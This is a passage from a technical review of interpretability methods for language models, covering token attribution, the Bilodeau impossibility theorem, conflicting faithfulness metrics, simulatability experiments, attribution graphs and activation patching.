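The missing information is still about the model's behaviour, and a few more runs would supply it. For example, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) measures how much the effect of one word depends on the other, and it equals 1 for the product and 0 for the average. Integrated Hessians, the method used in *Explaining Explanations* (2020), scores interactions between pairs of inputs and also depends only on the model's input-output function. So this example is a good argument against relying on one number per token, but it doesn't show that an explanation has to describe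 the model's internals.

### Equal behaviour, different computation

A second example does bear on internals. A program can multiply x₁ by x₂ directly, or it can compute

$$\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

At (1, 1), the second program finds a sum of 2 and a difference of 0, squares them to get 4 and 0, subtracts, and divides by 4 to get 1. Expanding the squares shows that it always gives x₁x₂. The two programs compute the same function, so a method that satisfies implementation invariance must give them the same scores, which are 1/2 and 1/2 for the methods above. A reader therefore can't tell from the scores which program produced the answer. A better baseline, more samples, interaction scores, or deletion tests wouldn't help, since these also depend only on the function.

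This argument holds only for models that agree on every possible input. Real models that agree on a test set usually differ on other inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared accurate models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, and found that their attributions differed widely even when their predictions matched. This doesn't violate the axiom, because models that match on a dataset can still be different functions. Similarly, a model that had memorised "Dallas, Austin" would probably fail on some obscure Texan town that a model using the state could answer correctly. Testing many prompts can therefore give evidence about which route a model uses, but it cannot rule out a different route that computes exactly the same function.

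The argument also covers only scores for the inputs. A researcher with access to the second program could instead score its intermediate sum and difference, which have no counterpart in the first program. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) similarly extends Integrated Gradients to internal neurons. But scores for internal values already partly describe the mechanism.

### Methods that break the axiom

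Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME all satisfy implementation invariance. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, don't. They start from the output and pass credit back through the network one layer at a time, so the result can depend on how the layers divide up the work. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with two small networks:

$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

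$$g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

The networks f and g compute the same function, because their inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, both output 1. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. In f, the value entering the final step rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) while the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves each input's contribution. In g, both rise by 1, so DeepLIFT keeps the full contributions.

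Sundararajan and colleagues regard such differences as arbitrary, since training could settle on either version of a function depending on its starting point. *Explaining Explanations* likewise objects that the scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says more neutrally that without the axiom, scores may carry information about the architecture, which could sound like an advantage to someone who wants to know how the model works.

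DeepLIFT scores f and g differently because g discards the first unit of x₁ before making any comparison and f doesn't. But nobody could work that out from the numbers 2 and −1, since a model that simply computed (2/3)x₁ − x₂ would receive the same scores at this input. DeepLIFT can also miss much larger differences. It gives 1/2 and 1/2 for the roundabout way of multiplying, just as the other methods do for direct multiplication. Its scores mix facts about the function with facts about the implementation, and a reader can't separate them. Studying the internal steps is a better way to learn how a model reached its output, although researchers have shown that circuit explanations may not be unique either.

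### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can predict from attribution scores what a model would do if one input changed, without examining its internals. They frame this as a hypothesis test about how the output changes as one feature j of an input x varies within a distance δ of its current value. The null hypothesis is that the output follows one curve over this range, perhaps a rising one, and the alternative is that it follows another, perhaps a falling one. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies a rule h that converts them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

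Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Each is the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. For any complete and linear attribution method, and any rule at all, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

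A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, so neither is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to follow either curve inside the range and a simple piecewise linear function outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

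A loan model with one feature, income, shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. Model A outputs z for an income of z. Model B outputs 3z up to an income of 1/2 and 2 − z after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so under completeness income must get a score of 1 in both. Yet a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The general proof starts with any two behaviours near the input and adjusts the models elsewhere until the scores match. Linearity extends the result to models with many features.

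This matters for recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a better decision, because a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output. A score of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, which is a problem for anyone looking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The scores don't guarantee that conclusion, although it may be true.

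Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what users can infer from the scores, but later papers sometimes misdescribe it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Sarpong and Commey cite it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

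Caraker and colleagues also proved an impossibility result and verified it with Lean, a program that checks proofs. When two features are strongly correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio often are, equally good models may rely on either one. No ranking of features by importance can then match each model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. But when a ranking flips after retraining, each version may be faithful to its own model, so we can learn little from this result about whether one model's scores are accurate.

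### Trained models

The theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case, and training might never produce a model with bends in the wrong places. They tested this on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained 10 networks, picked 20 test examples, and varied individual features by up to 10 percent of their range to measure how the output changed. They then checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the change, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

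SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, did much better on some of the tabular data but no better than guessing on the images. The experiments show that the problem also occurs in models that weren't constructed for a proof. But the networks were small and none processed text, so the results don't establish how often the scores fail for language models.

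Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

The theorem holds even for models whose output cannot change faster than some fixed rate. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports related failures of SHAP for these models and for models that are as smooth as one likes.

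Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the pessimistic case to more methods. They start with a class of models that the user considers possible, and keep only those that match the real model's output at the input. They count an explanation as informative if learning it leaves a smaller set of models that is less able, as a group, to fit random labels. This ability, called Rademacher complexity, is a standard measure of how varied a set of functions is.

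By this measure, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have the required gradient at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. But gradients become informative when both their size and their rate of change have known limits, and SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth. If a model's gradients are bounded, a developer can also make them informative by certifying that the explanation changes only slowly around the input. So a heat-map may be more informative when it comes with a guarantee about the model.

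By their standard, a gradient can correctly describe the model at one point and still count as uninformative, because it restricts the model's behaviour at other points so little. That matters to a regulator who wants to predict other decisions, but less to someone asking about a very small change to one input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients perfectly describe the effect of such a change if it is small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail even then.

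### From continuous inputs to tokens

Small changes are of little use for text because words can't be changed gradually. Replacing "Dallas" with "Houston" jumps from one embedding to another, and the gradient at "Dallas" may poorly predict the model's output after the replacement.

The impossibility theorem also carries over only in part. If a token is either present or absent, and every token contributes separately, a complete and linear score equals the effect of deleting the token. The loan trick doesn't work here because there are no other input values at which to change the model's behavior. For deletion, the score can fail only when the effect of one word depends on another, as in the first worked example. Replacement is harder because each position can hold any of many thousands of tokens, and a score that compares "Dallas" with a blank doesn't measure the effect of substituting "Houston".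 Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

Language models add a complication because their own earlier words become inputs. Nguyen describes a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the preceding tokens can receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", since those words help predict what comes next, but if only the prompt can receive credit, most goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, but they answer different questions. In tests on 120 factual questions, the model's own words received 29 percent of the total attribution and the user's question 25 percent. Nguyen warns against concluding from such a result that the prompt didn't matter, and asks researchers to state which output they are explaining, what they hold fixed and which tokens can receive credit.

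### Asking the model directly

Once someone has stated the question that precisely, they may not need attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest simply running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one feature within a range δ can raise the output by at least ε from a starting value of zero, and knows that the output never changes faster than a rate L. The user tries n random values and reports an effect if any of them raises the output above zero. This never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

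$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, for instance, 22 runs give a 90 percent chance of finding the effect. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether a model is using a ten-pixel watermark would take about 20,000 runs for the same level of confidence. That is a lot of computation, but it is possible and can be done without looking inside the model.

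Outsiders may not get that many runs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who don't trust a company's explanations and can see only its decisions and the explanations that come with them. The auditors pool these and check them for consistency. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. An auditor with a precise question about behaviour could skip the explanations and test the model directly, but only if the company allows enough queries.

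## Experiments that test token attributions against the model's behaviour

The usual way to test attribution scores is to alter the input and run the model again. If a score measures a word's influence, deleting a high-scoring word should change the output more than deleting a low-scoring one. Researchers have developed many measures based on this idea, and switching between them can reverse the verdict on the same explanation.

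### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output to be explained, such as the probability of the label "positive" for a film review x. Infidelity compares the changes that the token scores predict with the changes that actually occur:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the researcher chooses. If the changes are deletions, $\phi^\top I$ is the predicted drop in the output, calculated by adding up the deleted words' scores. The square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better.

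The other two measures apply to a rationale R, which is a set of words picked out as important, often the few with the highest scores:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The text $x^R$ contains only the words in the rationale, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains everything else. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when the input is $x^R$, so a low value is good, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the input is $x^{\setminus R}$, so a high value is good.

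Suppose a model gives the review "A great film with a superb cast" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.87 for "great" alone and 0.88 for the review with "great" deleted. As a rationale, "great" therefore has a sufficiency of 0.03, which is close to perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0.02, which is close to the worst possible. These scores are compatible because "great" and "superb" are each enough to produce the label, so deleting "great" barely changes the prediction.

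Infidelity doesn't settle the matter, because which scores have the lower infidelity depends on whether the researcher deletes the words one at a time or together. Suppose the probability falls by 0.40, to 0.50, when both words are deleted, and the remaining words have no effect. Scores of 0.02 for "great" and 0.03 for "superb" exactly predict the drop when either word is deleted alone, but they predict a drop of only 0.05 when both are deleted. The Shapley values, 0.195 and 0.205, exactly predict the drop when both are deleted but overestimate the drop from each single deletion by 0.175.

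### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four input features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Adding a feature never lowers its output, so the disagreement doesn't come from odd behaviour in the model. They compare three sets of attribution scores, and take the two highest-scoring features as the rationale each time:

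| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different row does best on each measure. The scores in the top row equal the drops in output when each feature is removed alone, so their infidelity is zero. But the two features with the highest scores in that row produce an output of only 1 when the other two are absent.

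To find out where such disagreements come from, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common three-part form: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the rule for judging the model's response to each, and the method for combining those judgements into one number. Some measures test whether attribution scores predict changes in the output. Others test whether altering the chosen features changes the output, or whether those features alone can support it.

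Shanklin and colleagues suggest that researchers disagree because their measures share an incomplete idea of faithfulness, rather than because they mean different things by it or measure the same quantity with different errors. The shared idea is that a faithful explanation is accurate about the model's behaviour. But an explanation can be accurate only if it has a definite meaning, and a highlight doesn't have one. Highlighting "great" could mean that the label depends on the word, or that the word is enough for the label. Researchers choose one of these readings when they choose a measure.

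On this view, people have to justify the choice case by case. Shanklin and colleagues list three sources of reasons: the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purposes it serves. They apply these to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. The same reasoning applies to the film review, where a developer who wants to know whether deleting "great" would change the label needs comprehensiveness, while someone checking whether a quoted passage is enough to support an answer needs sufficiency. Reporting either score simply as "faithfulness" would be misleading.

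The diagnosis is convincing for these eight measures, but what they have in common is partly due to how Shanklin and colleagues selected them. Their framework only includes measures that compare the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. They mention a rival conception, on which an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it, but none of the eight measures is of that kind. People can therefore use the framework to choose between behavioural tests, but not to decide whether a behavioural test is enough.

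### Unnatural inputs and inflated scores

These tests share a weakness with deletion-based attribution. The output may change just because removing words leaves unnatural text, such as a review reduced to the single word "great".

A rule that detects missing words can therefore inflate both measures without changing any prediction on a complete review. Suppose the film-review model outputs 0.50 when a few words are missing and 0.90 when most are missing. Gradient scores for complete reviews also stay the same, because complete reviews don't trigger the rule. But the comprehensiveness of "great" rises from 0.02 to 0.40, and its sufficiency improves from 0.03 to 0. The word "with" would get the same scores. This problem can arise even if nobody adds such a rule on purpose, because two models that agree on all normal text may react differently to missing words, and a comparison of their explanations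 would reflect that difference.

Huang and Chan found a related kind of inflation in measures that researchers had already adopted. Soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness blank words at random, which is meant to avoid broken text. For soft sufficiency, the chance of keeping a word equals its attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that gives high scores overall therefore keeps more of the text, which helps the model reproduce its original output. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and achieved a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients, a method with a proof behind it, kept about 18 words and achieved 0.089.

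Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. The ranking of the words, the model and its predictions all stay the same, but the result still changes, which shows how much the original measure depended on the overall size of the scores. They repeat the test for shares between 5 and 95 percent and summarise the whole curve.

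The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the model still receives texts with blanked-out words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose changing the model instead. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds models designed for interpretability, and they argue that the effect of removing a word is meaningful only if training prepared the model for missing words. They trained their model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts in which a mask marker replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all. A review with "great" masked therefore resembles the texts it was trained on.

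This kind of training removes one source of error for Steerling-8B and doesn't seem to hurt performance much. Madsen and colleagues report benchmark results within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The training doesn't help explain a model that someone else trained in the ordinary way. It also doesn't make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree, since a model fully trained to handle gaps could still output 0.88 when "great" is removed and 0.87 when "great" is the only word left.

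### Recent comparisons of methods

Huang and Chan used the corrected measures to compare eight attribution methods and a random baseline on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two small open models. The texts came from three classification datasets and two datasets of free-form writing. On sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average for both models, so the inflated result for random scores disappeared. But no method was clearly best, as seven of the eight were within 0.02 of one another for each model.

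The results for comprehensiveness were worse. On one model, random scores had a better average than three of the methods: attention weights, ReAGent (which replaces words with another model's suggestions) and Value Zeroing (which blanks a token's contribution inside the attention heads). On the other model, random scores had a better average than plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on both models. But on one of them it led only because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where all the values were unusually large. Over the other four datasets, Value Zeroing averaged 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55.

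Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when the test covered more than half of the words. They can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. A wrong ranking would be a serious problem for anyone who looks only at the few brightest words in a heat-map.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a passage's influence as the effect of deleting it. One of their tests deletes the highest-scoring passages and records the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. Another deletes many random sets of passages, adds up the scores of the remaining passages each time, and checks whether these totals rank the deletions in the same order as the answer's probabilities do. A method does well on the second test only if its scores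 help predict the effect of deleting arbitrary combinations of passages.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, starts from the attention weights. Averaging these over all heads gives poor attributions for some models because heads have different functions. AT2 therefore learns how much to count each head from a set of deletion experiments, and can then attribute a new answer without further deletions. In their tests, it was about as accurate as methods that run many deletions for every answer, and several times faster.

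A method that learns to predict the effects of deleting text has an advantage when it is tested on those predictions, so a test that uses its scores for something else is more informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the low-scoring parts of the context in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and the models' answers improved. If the high scores had gone to irrelevant passages, this pruning should have made the answers worse.

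### Do explanations help an observer predict the model?

Simulatability is how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs. These inputs can be normal questions rather than damaged ones. Simulatability can also be used to compare token scores directly with explanations written in sentences. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* for three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

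One experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions built from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage, and some questions have no answer in it. A model answered both questions. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the judge. Given the first question and the model's answer, it had to predict the model's answer to the follow-up question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The gain is how much the explanation changed the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's actual answer.

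Some explanations came from MExGen, an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and observes the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth put MExGen's top result into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o-mini phrase it more fluently. Other explanations came from the models themselves, which either justified an answer after giving it or wrote out a chain of thought first.

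| Explanation shown to the judge | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top evidence, reworded | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reason given after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

*Gains in exact-match accuracy, in percentage points, from Hong and Roth.*

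One example suggests why single tokens were useless. A model was asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and answered "Arthur Woolf". The top token was "Arthur". That attribution may well be correct, but the judge already had the answer, so the explanation gave it almost no new information.

The top sentence did much better, and the choice of sentence mattered. For Llama, the sentence that MExGen picked raised accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with about 4.5 for a randomly chosen one. Showing three sentences instead of one raised the average gain across the three models from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

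However, the judge's prompts, which Hong and Roth print in full, don't include the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives the judge a piece of the source text as well as information about the model. In the example, the sentence about Woolf also includes his 1804 invention of a method to reduce heating and cooling, which could help with a different question on the same passage. The reworded version keeps only the patent, which may be why rewording removed most of the gain. This fits Hong and Roth's conclusion that the information matters more than the fluency. The mixed explanation fits less well, because it contains the same sentence plus a token but helped less.

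The gain from the top sentence also depends on the judge. It fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points when Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The gain from chains of thought fell much less, from 24.0 to 17.9 points.

Chains of thought raise the same doubt as quoted sentences, because they also describe the passage. One chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have supplied. The judge then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded.

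Hong and Roth tested this by giving the judge one model's chain of thought while it predicted another model's answers:

| Model to be predicted | Gain from its own chain of thought | Gains from the other models' chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

Another model's reasoning provided 79 to 98 percent of the gain. A model's own reasoning always helped most, but by only 0.4 to 5.0 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task, and a small part may have been specific to the model. Hong and Roth draw the same conclusion. This makes the large numbers in the last row of the first table poor evidence that chains of thought reveal how a particular model works. There is more direct evidence on that question.

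In a further experiment, they trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three, with or without explanations in the training data. At test time, the small model received only the passage and the question. Template explanations based on attributions changed its accuracy by one point at most. Chains of thought from Llama raised it by 15.3 points and those from Mistral by 3.3. A quoted sentence thus seems to help only when the judge can read it.

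These results come from one dataset and use language models as judges, so they provide little evidence about what people would learn from the same explanations. They do show that an explanation can be simulatable without being faithful, or faithful without being simulatable. Llama's reasoning helped to predict Mistral's answers even though it isn't a faithful explanation of them, and a single token can be exactly what the model relied on without helping anyone predict its answer.

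### When the model's own words are inputs

The answers in Hong and Roth's experiment were a few words long. Longer outputs are harder to attribute because, as in Nguyen's translation example, much of the attribution can go to the model's own earlier words.

Token attributions could mislead a developer who wants to know why a model's summary of a document contains a false statement. The summary's words just before the false statement may get most of the attribution score, even if the document caused the error. To find out which part of the document led to the error, the developer has to hold the preceding part of the summary fixed and assign scores only to the document.

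Nguyen calls the full set of such choices an "attribution contract". It specifies the target output, the quantity being explained, what is held fixed, what can receive credit, and how the model generates text. These choices affect the results considerably. When Nguyen held a model's earlier words fixed instead of letting them receive credit, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens.

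Token attributions also depend on the scale used for the output. A token's logit, probability and log probability all describe the same prediction, yet when Integrated Gradients ranked the prompt tokens for each quantity, the correlations between the rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62. A heat-map that doesn't specify which quantity it explains is therefore ambiguous, though most readers wouldn't suspect it.

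The contract also determines what counts as a fair test. A researcher should alter only the parts that can receive credit, hold the rest fixed, and check how the model now scores the original output. Letting the model write a new answer would test something else. Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients this way by deleting or restoring words in order of importance. Its rankings beat random ones for 91 percent of target tokens with deletion and 78 percent with restoration. The method had failed to satisfy completeness on the same mixture-of-experts model, but the size of that failure was only weakly related to how well the rankings did. Evidently, a method can break this axiom and still identify the important words.

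Holding earlier words fixed has a drawback of its own. If a model works through a problem in several steps, much of the prompt's influence on the final answer passes through the intermediate steps, and fixing them cuts it off. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. (Its graphs connect pieces of text, unlike the attribution graphs of internal features that Lindsey and colleagues draw.)

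CAGE applies an ordinary attribution method to each sentence the model writes, scoring all the earlier sentences, whether they come from the prompt or from the model. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies influences along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the results. If A is the table of direct influences, the table of total influences is

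$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(\mathbf{1}-A)^{-1}$$

where **1** is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one intermediate step before its answer. The first sentence accounts for 0.8 of the influence on that step, and the second for 0.2. The step accounts for 0.6 of the influence on the answer, while the first sentence directly accounts for 0.1 and the second for 0.3. Direct scores alone make the second sentence look three times as important as the first. Including the indirect influence through the step reverses the order, because the first sentence then scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

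Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted prompt sentences in order of importance and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better than direct scores in all 80 comparisons in their main results. It improved the measures by an average of 11 percent on a fact-listing task and a set of multi-step questions, and by 16 percent on maths problems.

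The CAGE paper also reports a larger average gain of 40 percent on a different measure, attribution coverage. Its abstract describes this as a gain in faithfulness. The test adds irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measures what share of the relevant ones receive roughly equal credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. With one deletion-based method on Qwen 3 4B, for example, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44. But coverage assumes that the model uses all the relevant sentences about equally. A person would expect that of a good solution, so the measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The 80 deletion results are better evidence for CAGE, even though the gains are smaller.

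The method's simplifications also limit what its graphs can show. CAGE discards negative scores, so it loses any sentence that made the output less likely. Multiplying along paths assumes that influence passes from sentence to sentence in fixed proportions. In one example, a model lists facts from its prompt, and CAGE gives some credit for the later items to a fact that the model had already listed. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has used to avoid repeating itself. But CAGE would give that fact some credit whenever earlier output influenced later output, whatever the reason. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction of how influence spreads through the text, not as a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

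### Sentences instead of tokens

CAGE works with whole sentences, mainly to save computation. Highlighting whole sentences also keeps words together with others that change their meaning. In Huang and Chan's experiments, one review contained the phrase "very little positive", and several methods highlighted "positive" but not "very little", which reverses its meaning.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general terms, saying that tokens are ambiguous by themselves, while a sentence expresses a complete thought that a reader can connect with a statement in the answer. They designed their method for commercial models that return only text, without probabilities or internal values. They train one network to tell a model's real responses from mismatched ones, and a second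 network uses the first to pick out the prompt sentences that best fit a given part of the response.

A sentence in the prompt may fit a statement without having influenced it, though, because the model may have used a different sentence that also supports the statement. Rezaee and colleagues accept this and call their method observational, not causal. Deleting each sentence in turn and asking the model again would give better evidence, but would require more queries.

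Scoring larger units also loses detail. If a sentence contains both a person's job and their nationality, an investigator can't tell from a high score for the sentence which of them affected a hiring recommendation. A sensible procedure would be to find the important sentences first and then vary individual words within them.

### Finding the evidence and explaining its use

Token and sentence attributions are good at locating the evidence that an output depends on. Nguyen's rankings usually beat random ones, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved models' answers by discarding text they scored as unimportant. Attributions are less reliable for individual words than for passages, and any single deletion test can be misleading when evidence is redundant, as with "great" and "superb". An investigator can often use attributions to find out whether an answer came from an attached contract or an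 earlier email, and can confirm it by removing the document and asking again.

A token attribution can identify the evidence a model used without showing how the model used it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. The account of the game mentions successful kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and the model correctly answers 21. A good attribution for that answer would highlight all three distances, and it would look much the same whether the model had compared the numbers or picked the second one listed.

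Researchers can tell these two possibilities apart by changing the text. If the last kick becomes 19 yards and the answer changes to 19, the model didn't just take the middle number. With enough such changes, a researcher could become confident that the model reports the smallest distance. That is a much better explanation than a row of scores, and it still requires no access to the internals. But the model might find the smallest number by comparing the distances in pairs or by sorting them. As with the two programs for multiplying, no test of the outputs can distinguish procedures that always give the same answer, so researchers have to change something inside the model while it is running.

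## Experiments that intervene on the model's internal parts

The two programs for multiplying x₁ by x₂ always give the same output, but a researcher can tell them apart by changing a value partway through the calculation. The roundabout program first computes the sum and difference of its inputs, which the direct program doesn't do. The sum and difference are 4 and 2 for the input (3, 1), and 2 and 0 for (1, 1). Suppose the researcher runs the roundabout program on (1, 1) but replaces the sum with the 4 from the other run. The program then squares 4 instead of 2 and outputs (16 − 0)/4 = 4, which isn't the product of either pair.

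Researchers can do the same kind of experiment on a language model, because they can read and overwrite every activation. But a model has far more intermediate values than this program, and none of them is labeled.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find out where the model handles the landmark, a researcher takes these steps:

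1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish, and see how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
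5. Repeat this for other layers and token positions.

If the output moves towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. What the experiment locates depends on how the two prompts differ. Patching between English and Italian versions of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate the parts that select which fact about the landmark to recall. Setting an activation to zero is much less specific, because the output may change if the activation carried information about the landmark, the language or the requested fact. It also tends to put the model in a more unnatural state, much as deleting words leaves unnatural text.

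Copying in opposite directions can give opposite verdicts on the same component. Call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted, and suppose that component C produces "Rome" using signals from components A and B:

| How C uses A and B | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | "Rome" does not return | "Rome" disappears |
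| C needs only one | "Rome" returns | "Rome" stays |

The first kind of copying tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. The table gives two counterexamples. In the first row, A carries relevant information, but restoring it doesn't change the output while B is still corrupted. In the second, B keeps the output unchanged without A, just as "superb" did without "great" in the film review.

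A patching result also applies only to the difference between the chosen prompts. If a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the result won't show the parts of the model that determine the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

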